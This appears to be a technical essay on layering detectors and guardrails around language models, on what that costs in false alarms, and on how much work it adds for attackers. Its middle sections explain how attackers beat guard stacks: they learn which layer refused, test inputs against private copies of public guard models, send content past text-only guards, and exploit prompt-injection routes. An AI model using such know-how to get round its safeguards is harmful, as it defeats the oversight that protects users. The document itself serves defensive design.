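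Turning a score into a yes or no discards information. Suppose a request scores 1.9 on both detectors. The any-flag rule with thresholds of 2.32 lets it through, although a harmful request is almost five times as likely as a harmless one to produce those scores. Another request scores 2.4 on one detector and 0 on the other. The stack blocks it, although a harmless request is over 20 times as likely as a harmful one to produce those scores.

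The number to look at is the likelihood ratio:

ℓ(y) = P(y | harmful) / P(y | harmless)

where y stands for everything the detectors report about an item. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from 1933, guarantees that for a given false-alarm rate no rule catches more harmful items than one that blocks when ℓ is above a threshold. In the normal example with independent errors, ℓ rises with the sum of the two scores. The best rule therefore adds the scores and blocks if the total exceeds 2.90. At 2% false alarms it misses 0.39% of harmful requests, about a sixth of what either verdict rule misses. Correlation reduces the gain here too. If the two scores have a correlation of 0.5 among both harmful and harmless requests, score fusion misses 3.6%.

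Some operators receive only verdicts, for instance from an outside moderation service. In *Optimal ROC Curve for a Combination of Classifiers*, Barreno, Cárdenas and Tygar (2007) show how to find the best rules for combining them. With n detectors there are 2ⁿ possible patterns of verdicts. The operator estimates ℓ for each pattern, ranks the patterns by ℓ, and blocks those at the top of the list, going further down if the budget allows more false alarms. In the running example, ℓ is 2,025 when both detectors flag, 4.6 when only one does and 0.01 when neither does. Blocking only the first pattern is the all-flag rule, and blocking lone flags as well is the any-flag rule. Barreno and colleagues prove that both rules are among the best available if the detectors are independent and better than chance.

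The choice between them depends on how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm. In *Principled Reasoning and Practical Applications of Alert Fusion in Intrusion Detection Systems*, Gu, Cárdenas and Lee (2008) assign a loss to each missed intrusion and each false alarm and look for the rule with the lowest expected loss. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, about one double flag in six is real, but only one lone flag in 2,200 is. Blocking on a lone flag is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 2,200 times as bad as a false refusal. A developer might well accept that ratio for instructions for making a chemical weapon, but probably not for insults. Blocking on a double flag is worthwhile if a miss is about five times as bad.

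When verdicts are dependent, both standard rules can be wrong. In one of Barreno and colleagues' constructed examples, 50% of harmful items get flags from both detectors and 20% get none. For harmless items, both figures are 10%. The detectors therefore disagree on 30% of harmful items and 80% of harmless ones, so a lone flag makes harm less likely, while two passes make it more likely. At one point on the optimal curve, the best rule is to block whenever the detectors agree. A weighted vote in which every flag counts towards blocking cannot express that rule.

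Differences in detector quality matter more often in practice. Gu and colleagues recorded 30 minutes of web traffic at Georgia Tech and added attacks to it. They ran Snort, which looks for signatures of known attacks, and two anomaly detectors, PAYL and NetAD. They found that an alarm from PAYL alone deserved priority over a joint alarm from Snort and NetAD. The any-flag rule treats those two cases alike, and a majority vote wrongly ranks the joint alarm higher.

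Fusion requires good estimates of how often each pattern of detector outputs occurs, and these are hard to get. Each added detector doubles the number of possible patterns, so five detectors produce 32, and some will have few or no harmful examples to estimate from. Barreno and colleagues estimated the frequencies by counting patterns in training data. Their combined rules beat all five individual classifiers on four standard datasets, but they were unsure how well the method tolerates estimation errors. An attacker can also change how often each pattern occurs. If a rule releases some flagged items because items with the same pattern have usually been harmless, an attacker can try to produce that pattern.

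### Serial and parallel sensors

Engineers who design radar and sonar networks have studied whether sensors should report side by side or one after another. In the parallel arrangement, each sensor sends a verdict to a fusion centre, which decides. In the serial arrangement, each sensor passes its verdict to the next, which combines it with its own observation, and the last sensor decides. "Parallel" and "serial" here describe how information travels, so they don't correspond to the any-flag and all-flag rules.

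With two sensors, the best serial arrangement is at least as good as the best parallel one. *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors* (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997) gives a short proof. The second sensor can always reproduce the fusion centre's result by making its own decision and combining it with the first sensor's. But it also has its full observation, which the fusion centre never receives, so it may do better. In practice it uses two thresholds, a low one after a flag and a high one after a pass. In the running example, a flag from the first detector multiplies the odds of harm by 45 and a pass divides them by about 10, so the second detector's two thresholds should be far apart.

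The advantage does not last as the network grows. Viswanathan and colleagues calculated that three sensors in ordinary noise performed about equally well in either arrangement, and much worse than a central processor that received all the raw data. Viswanathan and Varshney report that with many sensors, the miss probability of a serial network falls towards zero much more slowly than that of a parallel one. One likely reason is that each sensor reduces everything before it to a single yes or no, which loses more information than passing along a score would.

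These results assume conditional independence, meaning that once we know whether an item is harmful, one sensor's observation provides no further information about another's. Viswanathan and Varshney call the general problem intractable without it, and even each sensor's best test is no longer a simple threshold on its own likelihood ratio. Guardrails that read the same prompt almost certainly violate the assumption, because some prompts are harder for all of them. The sensor literature still gives us good reason to pass an earlier detector's score to a later one, but it is unreliable for predicting guardrails' miss rates.

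### What a cascade saves and what it gives up

An escalation cascade is an extreme serial arrangement in which the later detectors don't run if the first one passes the input. Designers give up the information those detectors would add in order to save computation.

The classic example is the face detector in *Rapid Object Detection using a Boosted Cascade of Simple Features* (Viola and Jones, 2001). A face detector has to examine a huge number of small windows in a photograph, almost none of which contain a face. Viola and Jones arranged 38 classifiers in a row, starting with very simple ones, and dropped a window as soon as any classifier rejected it. The whole cascade used 6,061 image features but calculated only 10 per window on average. It ran about 15 times as fast as the detector then considered the fastest.

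Viola and Jones set the first thresholds in their face detector very low to avoid losing faces early. A classifier with only two features could keep every face in a validation set while discarding 60% of the other image windows. Even so, lowering the last stage's threshold let them detect more faces only until that stage accepted everything it received. After that, they had to remove stages.

Small losses add up over many stages. For 38 stages to keep 90% of harmful items, each stage can lose on average only about 0.28% of those that reach it.

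For two detectors, the average computing cost per request is

cost = c_A + e·c_B

where c_A and c_B are the costs of running each detector and e is the share of requests that A sends on to B. Suppose B costs 100 units, A costs 1, and they are otherwise the two detectors from the running example. With A at its usual threshold, the cascade costs about 3 units per request but misses 19% of harmful ones. If the designer lowers A's threshold until it misses only 1%, it sends on 15.7% of harmless requests and the cost rises to about 17 units. The cascade now misses 10.9%, compared with 10% for B alone, and its false-alarm rate is 0.3% instead of 2%. That looks like a good bargain, since it saves 83% of the computation for about one percentage point of extra misses. The designer could also lower B's threshold until false alarms return to 2%, which would bring the misses down to 2.4%.

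This assumes that a detector using a hundredth of the compute is equally accurate, which is optimistic. A weaker first detector might miss about half of harmful requests at a 2% false-alarm rate. To miss only 1% of harmful requests, it would have to send 63% of harmless ones to the second detector, and the cascade would use about 64 units of compute. A cascade therefore saves a lot of compute only if the first detector is already fairly accurate.

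### A measured cost on harmless traffic

Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured the harm that stacked filters do to a language-model agent when nobody is attacking. The agent stores facts from a conversation and retrieves them later. Attackers can plant false memories in such an agent, so researchers have proposed filters for what it stores and retrieves. Bhowmik ran four of these filters, separately and together, on five long, harmless conversations and repeated every run three times. Any one filter could remove content, as under the any-flag rule.

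Two of the filters never fired. One searched for typical attack phrases, and the other checked each message's source, which the test data did not include. A third used a language model to judge whether each new message looked suspicious, and blocked 9 of 2,250. The fourth used the model to decide whether to trust each retrieved memory, and dropped 169 of 7,650, or 2.2%.

The agent retrieved ten memories for each question, so the small rate per memory became a much larger rate per question. When the fourth filter ran alone, 14.9% of questions lost at least one memory. An audit of 50 dropped memories found that only 2 of the removals were justified. Of the other 48 removals, 26 dropped a memory relevant to the question, but only 3 of those turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

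Stacking all four filters added 4.5% to the agent's token use, the sum of 1.5% and 3.0% for the two that call a model. Bhowmik detected no loss of accuracy, but the margins of error ranged from 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points, so he could have missed a small one. Two of the four filters added no false alarms, which makes this an easy test of stacking. When Bhowmik first wrapped the filters around one another during development, the fourth lost access to the memory store and failed on every question until he fixed it.

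A single detector can disrupt ordinary tasks far more than this stack did. Bhowmik cites a result from AgentDojo, a test of attacks on agents, in which one detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on these tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

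## What a second layer costs the attacker

An attacker who fails can usually try again, so a joint miss rate doesn't measure how much work an attack takes. If a detector misses one in 1,000 of an attacker's inputs, and the tries are independent, the attacker needs 1,000 tries on average to succeed. A second layer with the same miss rate may raise that to a million, or only to 2,000.

### Search costs that multiply or add

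Let p1 and p2 be the chances that a single try gets past each layer. If the same try has to pass both layers, and the layers fail independently, the attacker needs on average

1/(p1·p2)

tries. If the attacker can instead solve each layer separately and then combine the solutions, the average is about

1/p1 + 1/p2

If two layers each miss 1 attempt in 1,000, independently of each other, an attacker who must get past both at once needs 1,000,000 attempts on average, while one who can work on each layer separately needs 2,000. A third layer of the same quality raises these figures to a billion and 3,000. Whether each new detector multiplies the attacker's difficulty therefore depends on how the attacker can search, as well as on whether the detectors miss independently.

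Even if the attacker can't separate the layers, correlated misses reduce the average number of tries needed, which is 1/P(both miss). With these miss rates, the average would be a million if misses were independent, but it falls to about 9,900 with a miss correlation (φ) of 0.1. With a φ of 0.5 it is about 2,000, so solving the layers separately would no longer save the attacker any tries.

Combining two solutions may also fail, because a change that gets an input past one detector can undo the change that got it past the other. If a combination works with probability s, and the attacker starts again after each failure, the attack takes about (1/p1 + 1/p2)/s tries. With s = 0.1 that is 20,000 tries, still a fiftieth of the million given by the product. The attacker would need a million tries only if combinations failed 99.8% of the time.

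In the favourable case of Littlewood and Strigini's server example, each server has its own password, but the attacker's total effort is still only the sum of N searches of ordinary length. They also discuss the internet's 13 root name servers, which help computers look up web addresses and were designed so that any one of them could keep the service going. Physically attacking all 13 sites takes nearly 13 times the effort of attacking one. But attackers who hijack other people's computers for a mass attack over the network can reach all 13 with much less effort.

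### A PIN checked in two halves

Wi-Fi Protected Setup was meant to make it easy to connect devices to a home network. One of its options required only the router's eight-digit PIN. When a guess was wrong, the router's reply revealed whether the first half was right, so an attacker could find the first four digits before guessing the rest.

Checking a WPS PIN in halves cut the longest possible search from 10 million guesses to 11,000, a factor of about 900. The PIN has eight digits, but the last is a checksum that anyone can calculate from the other seven, so only 10 million PINs are valid. The first half takes up to 10,000 guesses, and the second, which includes the checksum, takes up to 1,000. The original advisory, CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), gives the reduction as 10⁸ guesses to 11,000, but its starting figure counts every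 eight-digit number, including those with invalid checksums.

Viehböck (2011), in *Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup*, calculated how long the search would take at 1.3 seconds per guess, with and without a lock-out after repeated failures. The table compares his figures with the same calculation for a router that checks the whole PIN at once.

| Lock-out | Longest search, PIN checked in halves | Longest search, whole PIN checked at once |
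|---|---|---|
| None | 4 hours | 150 days |
| One hour after every 15 failures | 31 days | 76 years |
| One hour after every 5 failures | 92 days | 229 years |

The strictest lock-out makes the search about 550 times longer, whether the router checks the PIN in halves or all at once. This roughly makes up for the mistake of checking it in halves, but a router that had the lock-out and checked the whole PIN at once would have been out of reach. With the lock-out, searching the halves takes 92 days. Viehböck doubted that this was enough to stop a determined attacker, since a router typically runs for months. Many routers had no lock-out at all.

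Detectors are usually harder to attack separately than the halves of a PIN. The first four digits stay correct whatever digits follow, but two detectors often read the same text, so changing it to get past one can affect the other's result.

### What the attacker can learn, vary and copy

The attacker could search for each half of the PIN separately, adding the numbers of guesses instead of multiplying them, only because the router's reply revealed which half was wrong. Otherwise, an attacker who had guessed the first half correctly could not have known it. MITRE's *CWE-204*, an entry in a public catalogue of software weaknesses, describes the same mistake in login pages. If a page shows one message for an unknown username and another for a wrong password, an attacker can confirm the username before guessing the password. MITRE recommends using the same message for both failures and keeping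 any details in internal logs.

A refusal can leak information to an attacker if it shows which layer caused it. Anthropic's developer documentation, *Handle streaming refusals*, explains that the interface returns a refusal code, a category and an explanation when a classifier intervenes. Honest developers' software can then recognise the refusal and retry the request on another model. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025) recommends making refusals look alike whichever component caused them, and keeping guard models and closely related models out of public reach. An operator has to weigh the security benefit of uniform refusals against the inconvenience to honest customers, who may find it harder to see why a request failed.

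The attacker also has to change one part of an input without disrupting another. This is easiest if each detector reads a different part, as the two halves of the PIN check did. It is harder if a detector reads the whole exchange, since a change anywhere may affect its verdict. Adding the detectors' scores and applying one threshold also helps the defender a little, because the stack then produces no separate verdicts for the attacker to learn from.

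An attacker who has a copy of a layer can test requests against it without the operator seeing them. Suppose an operator uses a publicly available guard model as one of two independent layers, each with a miss rate of 0.001. The attacker can test candidates on the copy and send only those that pass. Finding one that passes both layers still takes about a million candidates on average, but only about 1,000 of them reach the operator. The rest use some of the attacker's computing time but don't trigger any alarms. With copies of both layers, the attacker could do the entire search privately, and the operator would see only a single, successful request.

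An attacker also benefits when many companies use the same guard model, because they can do the search once and spread the effort over all of them. *Synergistic Security for the Industrial Internet of Things* (Laszka, Abbas and colleagues, 2018) makes a similar assumption in its model of industrial control systems, where an attacker who finds a flaw in one type of component can typically compromise every instance of it.

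### Failed tries that cost accounts

The number of tries is a poor measure of attacker cost if some tries are much more expensive than others. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, propose a formula that counts flagged tries separately:

cost = Q_total·c₀ + Q_flagged·c_flagged

Q_total is the number of tries, c₀ is the basic cost of each try, Q_flagged is the number of tries that a detector flags, and c_flagged is the extra cost of each flagged try, such as a suspended account.

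Being flagged can raise the cost of a post far above the basic cost of publishing it. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports that an account on the social network X can publish up to 2,400 posts a day but loses its access after about 5 to 10 flagged ones. If an attacker needs a new account after reaching either limit, a flagged post costs 240 to 480 times as much as an unflagged one.

As an example with invented prices, suppose a try costs $0.01, a new account costs $2, and the operator bans an account after five flags. Each flag then costs the attacker $0.40. The table uses two layers that each miss one try in 1,000, independently of each other.

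| What the attacker faces | Average tries sent to the operator | Cost without bans | Cost with bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 1,000 | $10 | $410 |
| Two layers, solved separately | 2,000 | $20 | $820 |
| Two layers passed in the same try, with a private copy of one | 1,000 | $10 plus computing | $410 plus computing |
| Two layers passed in the same try | 1,000,000 | $10,000 | $410,000 |

Bans make every attack about 41 times as expensive, but an attacker who must pass both layers in the same try still pays 500 times as much as one who can work out how to pass each layer separately. An attacker who buys a new account keeps what they learned with the old one, so a ban adds to the price but doesn't force them to start the search over.

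The result changes if the operator can recognise the attacker and stop the whole campaign. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that even attacks designed to be stealthy get a few hundred queries flagged, which is plenty to alert a defender. The next table gives the chance that the attacker succeeds before the operator steps in.

| Tries before the operator stops the attacker | One layer | Two layers, solved separately | Two layers passed in the same try |
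|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.001% | 0.0005% |
| 300 | 26% | 3.7% | 0.03% |
| 2,000 | 86% | 59% | 0.2% |

A second layer only doubles the average length of the attacker's search, but with a limit of 300 tries it cuts the chance of success to a seventh. With a limit of five, being able to beat the layers one at a time hardly helps, because the attacker needs two lucky tries out of five instead of one try that beats both layers. A second layer is therefore much more useful to an operator who notices repeated failures than to one who allows unlimited tries.

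An attacker can also try to learn from queries that no detector flags. In tests by Debenedetti and colleagues, existing attacks on an image classifier had at least half their queries flagged. The researchers reduced the number of flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3, but one of their attacks avoided up to 44% of the flags by making 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries. They thought this was worthwhile only if a flag hurt the attacker about 1,000 times as much as an ordinary query. These attacks were on images, and there is no reason to expect the same numbers for text.

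Bans also hurt innocent users if the detectors raise many false alarms. Someone who sends 50 harmless requests a week to a detector with a 2% false-alarm rate collects one flag a week on average, so a five-flag rule would ban them in about five weeks. With two such detectors under the any-flag rule and independent false alarms, it would take about two and a half weeks. An operator who bans people therefore needs either far fewer false alarms or a rule that lets old flags expire.

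### Rare inputs that every layer misses

So far the attacker has drawn tries at random, and each try had the same chance of success. Real inputs differ in difficulty. A test on a sample of inputs estimates the average of θA(x)·θB(x), the chance that both detectors miss input x, whereas an attacker looks for the maximum

max θA(x)·θB(x)

over all the inputs that would serve the attacker's purpose. The average may be tiny while the maximum is close to 1.

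Suppose one harmful input in 10,000 belongs to a class that both detectors always miss. On all other inputs, each detector misses 1%, independently of the other. The joint miss rate is then 0.02%, and the correlation between their misses (φ) is only about 0.01, so the detectors look almost independent. An attacker who discovers the class gets through every time, but a test set of 1,000 harmful items has a 90% chance of containing no example of it.

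An attacker who draws from the same mix as the test needs 5,000 tries on average for the first success, and half of these first successes come from the rare class. If the attacker then recognises what the input had in common with others of its kind, the next success takes one try. Attackers can also publish what they found, so most people who use it never have to search. An operator should therefore consider separately how much effort the first success takes and how much later ones take.

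Averaging over types of attack hides the same problem on a larger scale. On one of the models Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, a filter for improbable text blocked all 100 prompts with a standard suffix and none of 100 fluent ones, so its average block rate of 50% doesn't describe how it performed against either attack.

The average can also understate the value of diversity. In the earlier example, each detector misses 91% of the attacks that are hard for it and 1% of the rest. If the same attacks are hard for both, an attacker who sends only those needs about 1.2 tries. If different attacks are hard for each, even the attacker's best input gets past both only 0.91 × 0.01, or 0.91%, of the time, which means about 110 tries. The diverse pair's joint miss rate is therefore 91 times lower against an attacker who picks the worst input, compared with about 44 times lower on average over all attacks.

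The strongest-layer limit for each type of attack still applies in this setting, but an operator has to use the highest of these limits instead of their average. In the earlier example with role-play and encoded text, the average limit was 3%, but an attacker who always chooses encoded text faces a limit of 4%. The 4% limit covers only attackers who choose between these two types, and within either type there may be a narrower class of attacks that both detectors miss more often.

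### Routes that skip a layer

A layer doesn't make an attack harder if the attack doesn't pass through it. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) tested guards that read only text on plainly worded harmful requests that reached the model by another channel. In one test, a guard gave the same output for 300 inputs that ranged from obviously harmful to obviously innocent, because it never received the part that differed. Retraining such a guard to recognise harmful requests better wouldn't help. The operator has to pass it the missing content, and the paper notes that this gap can be closed.

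*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives made-up success rates for attacks on a company's AI assistant. The attacks include prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker slips into the text a model reads. A direct injection is in the user's own prompt, and an indirect one is in material the model retrieves. The table shows the share of attempts that get through as the company adds layers.

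| Type of attack | Model alone | With input classifier | With output filter too | With a control aimed at this attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct injection | 40% | 12% | 6% | – |
| Indirect injection | 80% | 76% | 42% | 4.2% (a separate, isolated model handles untrusted material) |
| Retrieval of documents the user may not see | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% (access control on each document) |

Three layers let through 6% of direct injections and stop no unauthorised retrievals. In the same example, they wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests. If the company added more classifiers of the same sort, they would wrongly block more legitimate requests and still stop no unauthorised retrievals.

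When several routes lead to the same goal, the attacker takes the one with the lowest total:

attacker cost = min over routes (cost of passing all the layers on that route)

Suppose one route into a chatbot passes through two layers and takes an attacker a million tries, while a second route passes through only one of those layers and takes 1,000. The attacker can then beat the stack in 1,000 tries. Improving the other layer tenfold where it is already installed would not change that number, but adding it to the second route could raise the number to a million. The weakest route therefore determines how many tries the attacker needs, but on any single route the attacker has to get past every layer, weak or strong. Only routes to the same goal should be compared this way, since someone who wants instructions for a weapon gains nothing from a way to read a company's payroll.

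The same applies to Littlewood and Strigini's example, in which compromising one server subverts the whole set. An attacker who compromises that server doesn't have to get through the others, even if they are well defended.

In *The Impact of Network Design Interventions on CPS Security*, Oruganti, Naghizadeh and Ahmed (2021) model such routes mathematically in vehicles and other computer-controlled physical systems. A defender spreads a fixed security budget over the components, and an attacker then chooses the most damaging path to a target. Spending x on a component multiplies the chance of breaking it by e⁻ˣ. Adding another safeguard to the only path lowers the attacker's chance of reaching the target. Adding a new entry point, such as a Wi-Fi connection beside Bluetooth, raises the expected damage even if the defender spends the budget as well as possible.

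If a defender's budget can cut the chance of a break-in at one entrance to a hundredth of what it was, splitting it evenly between two entrances cuts the chance only to a tenth at each. Oruganti and colleagues find that it can then be better to spend more on a component where the two paths meet. In their model the defender also suffers a loss when an attacker takes over an entrance. A chatbot operator may lose nothing until a harmful answer gets out, and in that case, under their formula, the best choice is to spend the entire budget where all the routes meet. In many stacks that place is the check on the final answer, provided every route passes through it.

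### Whose effort counts

Different teams or companies often look after different layers and routes. For example, a laboratory trains the model to refuse, and a business that builds on the model adds its own filters. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* analyses how much effort people put into a shared defence when each considers only their own costs and losses. It uses three cases that the economist Jack Hirshleifer studied in 1983 and illustrates them with a city wall. The city's safety may depend on the builders' total effort, on the lowest point of the wall, or, if there are several walls, on the highest one.

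All three cases occur in stacks of detectors. Layers that an attacker can defeat one at a time resemble the total-effort case, because their costs add up. Separate routes to the same goal resemble the wall with a low point. Under the any-flag rule, detectors whose misses overlap completely resemble several walls, because only the strongest one matters. Layers that an attacker must pass in a single try fit none of the three cases, because their costs multiply.

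Suppose, for example, that effort x protects the system with probability 1 − e⁻ˣ and each unit of effort costs 1. A successful attack costs company A 10 and company B 4. The table shows the probability that the system is protected.

| What protection depends on | Each company decides alone | The companies minimise their combined costs |
|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 90% | 93% |
| The lowest effort | 75% | 86% |

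In the total-effort case, A makes all the effort and B makes none, because A's effort already protects B well enough. Varian calls this free riding. When the lowest effort counts, the outcome depends on B, which has less to lose. A could do more, but its extra effort would be wasted. The 75% is the best the companies can expect if each decides alone. If both do less, neither gains by doing more on its own, so they can get stuck at a lower level.

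Varian finds that if participants' costs of effort vary, adding participants makes a system more reliable when reliability depends on their total effort. It makes the system less reliable when reliability depends on the lowest effort, because one of many participants is likely to find effort very expensive. Similarly, the more routes an attacker can choose from, the easier the easiest is likely to be. If the time needed to break each route is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1,000 hours, a single route takes 500 hours on average, the easiest of four takes 200, and the easiest of nine takes 100. A company that adds ways to reach its model should expect attacks to get easier unless it checks each new route against a minimum standard.

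Varian's analysis of liability supports such a standard. When security depends on total effort, it works to charge the losses to whoever can prevent them most cheaply. When security depends on the lowest effort, making someone pay whenever the system fails is not enough in general, because the party that pays can't fix someone else's weak point. He shows that a negligence rule can work instead. Under that rule, a court sets a level of care, and only those who fall short of it pay.

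He also adds an attacker, whose effort cancels out the defender's. If the defender's cost of effort, relative to their stakes, is lower than the attacker's, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it that way. Otherwise the defender has to do everything possible and the attacks continue. A second layer that only doubles the cost of an attack therefore deters a narrow group, which at the invented prices above is those who value success at between $410 and $820. If the attacker has to pass both layers in the same try, the second layer deters everyone who values success at less than $410,000.

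## Software versions, antivirus engines and intrusion detectors on fixed samples

Decades before developers put guardrails around language models, software engineers measured how often separately built programs fail together. Security researchers later did the same for antivirus engines and intrusion detectors. In each study, every program or detector receives the same inputs, and nobody changes an input because a detector flagged it. The results are therefore joint miss rates for a fixed mix of inputs.

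### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar reflections and decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program then had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a common set would have removed the same faults from all of them.

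Knight and Leveson ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs. Each run produced 241 results, which they compared with those of a 28th program that had already passed several million tests. A program failed on an input if it crashed or got any of the 241 results wrong.

The programs were individually reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. The actual number was 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed. The difference is about 100 standard deviations, too large to be explained by chance.

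The published counts also show how much redundancy would have helped. The table averages over every possible pair and trio of the 27 programs.

| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs if independent | Failures per million inputs observed |
|---|---|---|
| One program | 702 | 702 |
| Two programs, both fail | 0.4 | 13 |
| Three programs, at least two fail | 1.1 | 37 |

A pair failed together about 36 times as often as independence predicts, but only 1/54 as often as a single program failed, so the second version was still well worth having. The row for pairs is the relevant one for detectors under the any-flag rule. With ordinary programs, engineers can't tell which of two conflicting answers is right, so they usually want a third version for a majority vote.

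Pairs varied widely around these averages. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of those and 613 others. The correlation (φ) between their failures is 0.59, and the Irvine program could not have corrected any of the Virginia program's failures. In 54 of the 90 Virginia–Irvine pairs in which both programs failed at least once, they never failed on the same input. This is weak evidence of diversity, because failures were so rare that many pairs would have had no joint failure by chance.

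Knight and Leveson found 45 faults, about half of which involved two or more programs. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. This mistake made each program fail between 71 and 206 times, but it made more than one fail on the same input only eight times. Two other programs overlooked the same case in a test of whether three points lie on a line. One failed on 231 inputs as a result, and the other failed on 37 of those same inputs. How often a shared mistake makes programs fail together therefore depends on the rest of each program.

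### The dispute over the experiment

Supporters of multi-version programming attacked the study for years, mainly Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA and his former students John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. Knight and Leveson quote and answer these critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which presents their own side of the dispute.

One complaint was that students working alone on a small class project, with no imposed development method, had produced poor programs. Knight and Leveson replied that the programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, compared with 27% in an earlier UCLA experiment. They conceded that the comparison might be unfair because the UCLA inputs may have been unusually difficult. They also pointed out that one participant had more than ten years of professional experience, yet his program's failures coincided with those of a student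 who had none.

In a later UCLA experiment with six versions, the critics removed 82 faults before acceptance and found only one identical pair. Knight and Leveson answered that counting identical faults does not test independence, which is a property of failures. Some of the joint failures in their own experiment came from faults in unrelated parts of the programs. They added that the UCLA specification ran to 64 pages and prescribed algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ.

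Knight and Leveson had the stronger argument. A stricter development process might well reduce joint failures, but they had measured independence and their critics had not. A NASA team that included Kelly then ran 20 programs from four universities on 921,000 inputs, in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*. According to Knight and Leveson, that experiment also rejected independence. Voting still cut failures thirtyfold, from 0.6% of inputs for a single program to 0.02% for a trio.

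Knight and Leveson claimed only that independence did not hold for the problem they had chosen, not that multiple versions were useless. Whether multiple versions help has become a practical question again, because language models have made extra versions easy to write and people have begun to experiment with them, as Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports.

In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli argue that when software must almost never fail, no experiment could justify assuming that its versions fail independently. Independence is easier to test in detectors, because they miss so many attacks that a test of ordinary size can count the ones that several detectors all miss.

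### Antivirus engines under three rules

In *Diverse Protection Systems for Improving Security*, Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2012) studied antivirus engines using 1,599 malicious programs that a network of honeypots (decoy computers set up to attract attacks) had collected over 178 days in 2008. Every sample went to VirusTotal, a website that scans files with many vendors' engines, each day for up to 30 days. This gave up to 47,970 combinations of sample and day for each of 32 engines.

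No engine caught everything, but the best missed only 0.027% of these combinations. Bishop and colleagues dropped the six engines that missed more than 10%, partly because including them would have made diversity look better than it is. They then tried every possible set of the remaining 26.

Under the any-flag rule, 80 of the 325 pairs missed nothing. The table shows how the share of sets that missed nothing changed with set size, both under this rule and under a majority vote.

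| Engines in the set | Missed nothing, any-flag rule | Missed nothing, majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 52% | 4.6% |
| 5 | 87% | 4.9% |
| 7 | 97% | 5.2% |
| 11 | 99.98% | 5.5% |
| 15 | 100% | 5.3% |
| 25 | 100% | 0% |

The hardest cases explain both ends of the table. On at least one day, one sample escaped 14 of the 26 engines, the most that any sample escaped. Any set of 15 engines therefore includes at least one that caught each sample, so every such set has a perfect record under the any-flag rule. A vote that needs 13 flags would have missed the hardest sample, because at most 12 engines caught it that day. Adding engines to a majority vote also raises the number of flags it needs.

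Bishop and colleagues tried a third rule, which blocks a file once two or three engines flag it, however many engines there are. Adding engines does help under this rule. About 90% of sets missed nothing with five or six engines when one flag was required, and with about eight when two were required. As a rule of thumb, each additional flag required two more engines. An operator who doesn't trust a single flag can therefore require a second with a moderate increase in misses, provided the required number stays fixed as engines are added.

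"Missed nothing" is a harsh standard because a set fails it with a single miss, so average miss rates are more useful. Pairs under the any-flag rule missed roughly a tenth as much as single engines, and 2-out-of-3 votes missed about a fifth as much. Both reductions are smaller than they would have been if the engines had missed samples independently. The published ranges imply that the 26 engines missed at most 4.4% on average, so independent pairs would have cut misses at least 23-fold.

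### The difficulty curve and the time at risk

Bishop and colleagues also measured each sample's difficulty, defined as the share of scans in which it escaped detection. The median difficulty was 10.6% with all 32 engines, 0.9% with the best 26 and zero with the best ten. All of the best ten caught at least three quarters of the samples in every scan. Yet some samples had a difficulty above 50% in all three groups.

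Better engines made most samples easy to detect but left a few about as hard as before. The difficulty model predicts that multiplying miss rates produces the largest errors in this situation. But when one engine missed one of the 160 hardest samples for weeks, another often caught it at once, which is why the any-flag rule worked so well.

These engines look for signatures, patterns that a vendor writes after seeing a malicious file. The vendor should eventually add a signature for a file its engine missed, so a miss is often temporary. In *Diversity for Security* (2011), an earlier paper on the same data, Bishop and colleagues call the period before detection the time at risk. If one vendor needs three days to write a signature and another needs ten, a user who runs both engines under the any-flag rule is exposed for three days. Vendors have different priorities, so the fastest one varies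 from sample to sample.

The average delay can mislead a buyer. One engine in the study had a shorter average time at risk than another but left more samples undetected for the full 30 days. An operator choosing a second layer would want to know about those samples, because a second engine that is only faster on files the first already detects won't catch them.

Every sample in the study was malicious, so the study could not measure false alarms. Bishop and colleagues left out harmless files because they doubted that anyone could agree on a representative collection. The comparison between rules therefore covers only how well they catch malicious samples, and the large gap in the table might shrink or disappear if every rule were held to the same false-alarm rate.

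### The same test four years later

In *Does Malware Detection Improve With Diverse AntiVirus Products?*, Cukier, Gashi and colleagues (2013) repeated the test with 922 samples that honeypots collected in August 2012. They started with 42 engines and kept 35. The gains from combining engines were smaller than in the earlier test. Under 12% of pairs and under 24% of trios detected every sample, and sets needed six engines, rather than three, before more than half of them did so. One sample escaped detection by as many as 31 engines.

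A single file of that kind is enough to keep 78% of all pairs and 69% of all trios from being faultless. Most of the apparent decline since 2008 could therefore come from one file, which is a good reason to prefer average miss rates to counts of faultless sets.

Majority voting seemed to do much better than in the first study. More than 34% of the 14-out-of-27 and 15-out-of-29 votes missed nothing, compared with at most 5.5% before. This is hard to reconcile with the item that 31 of 35 engines missed, because only four engines could have flagged it and a majority needed at least 14. VirusTotal did not always return a verdict from every engine, which may explain the conflict. The result is only weak evidence for voting until the conflict is resolved.

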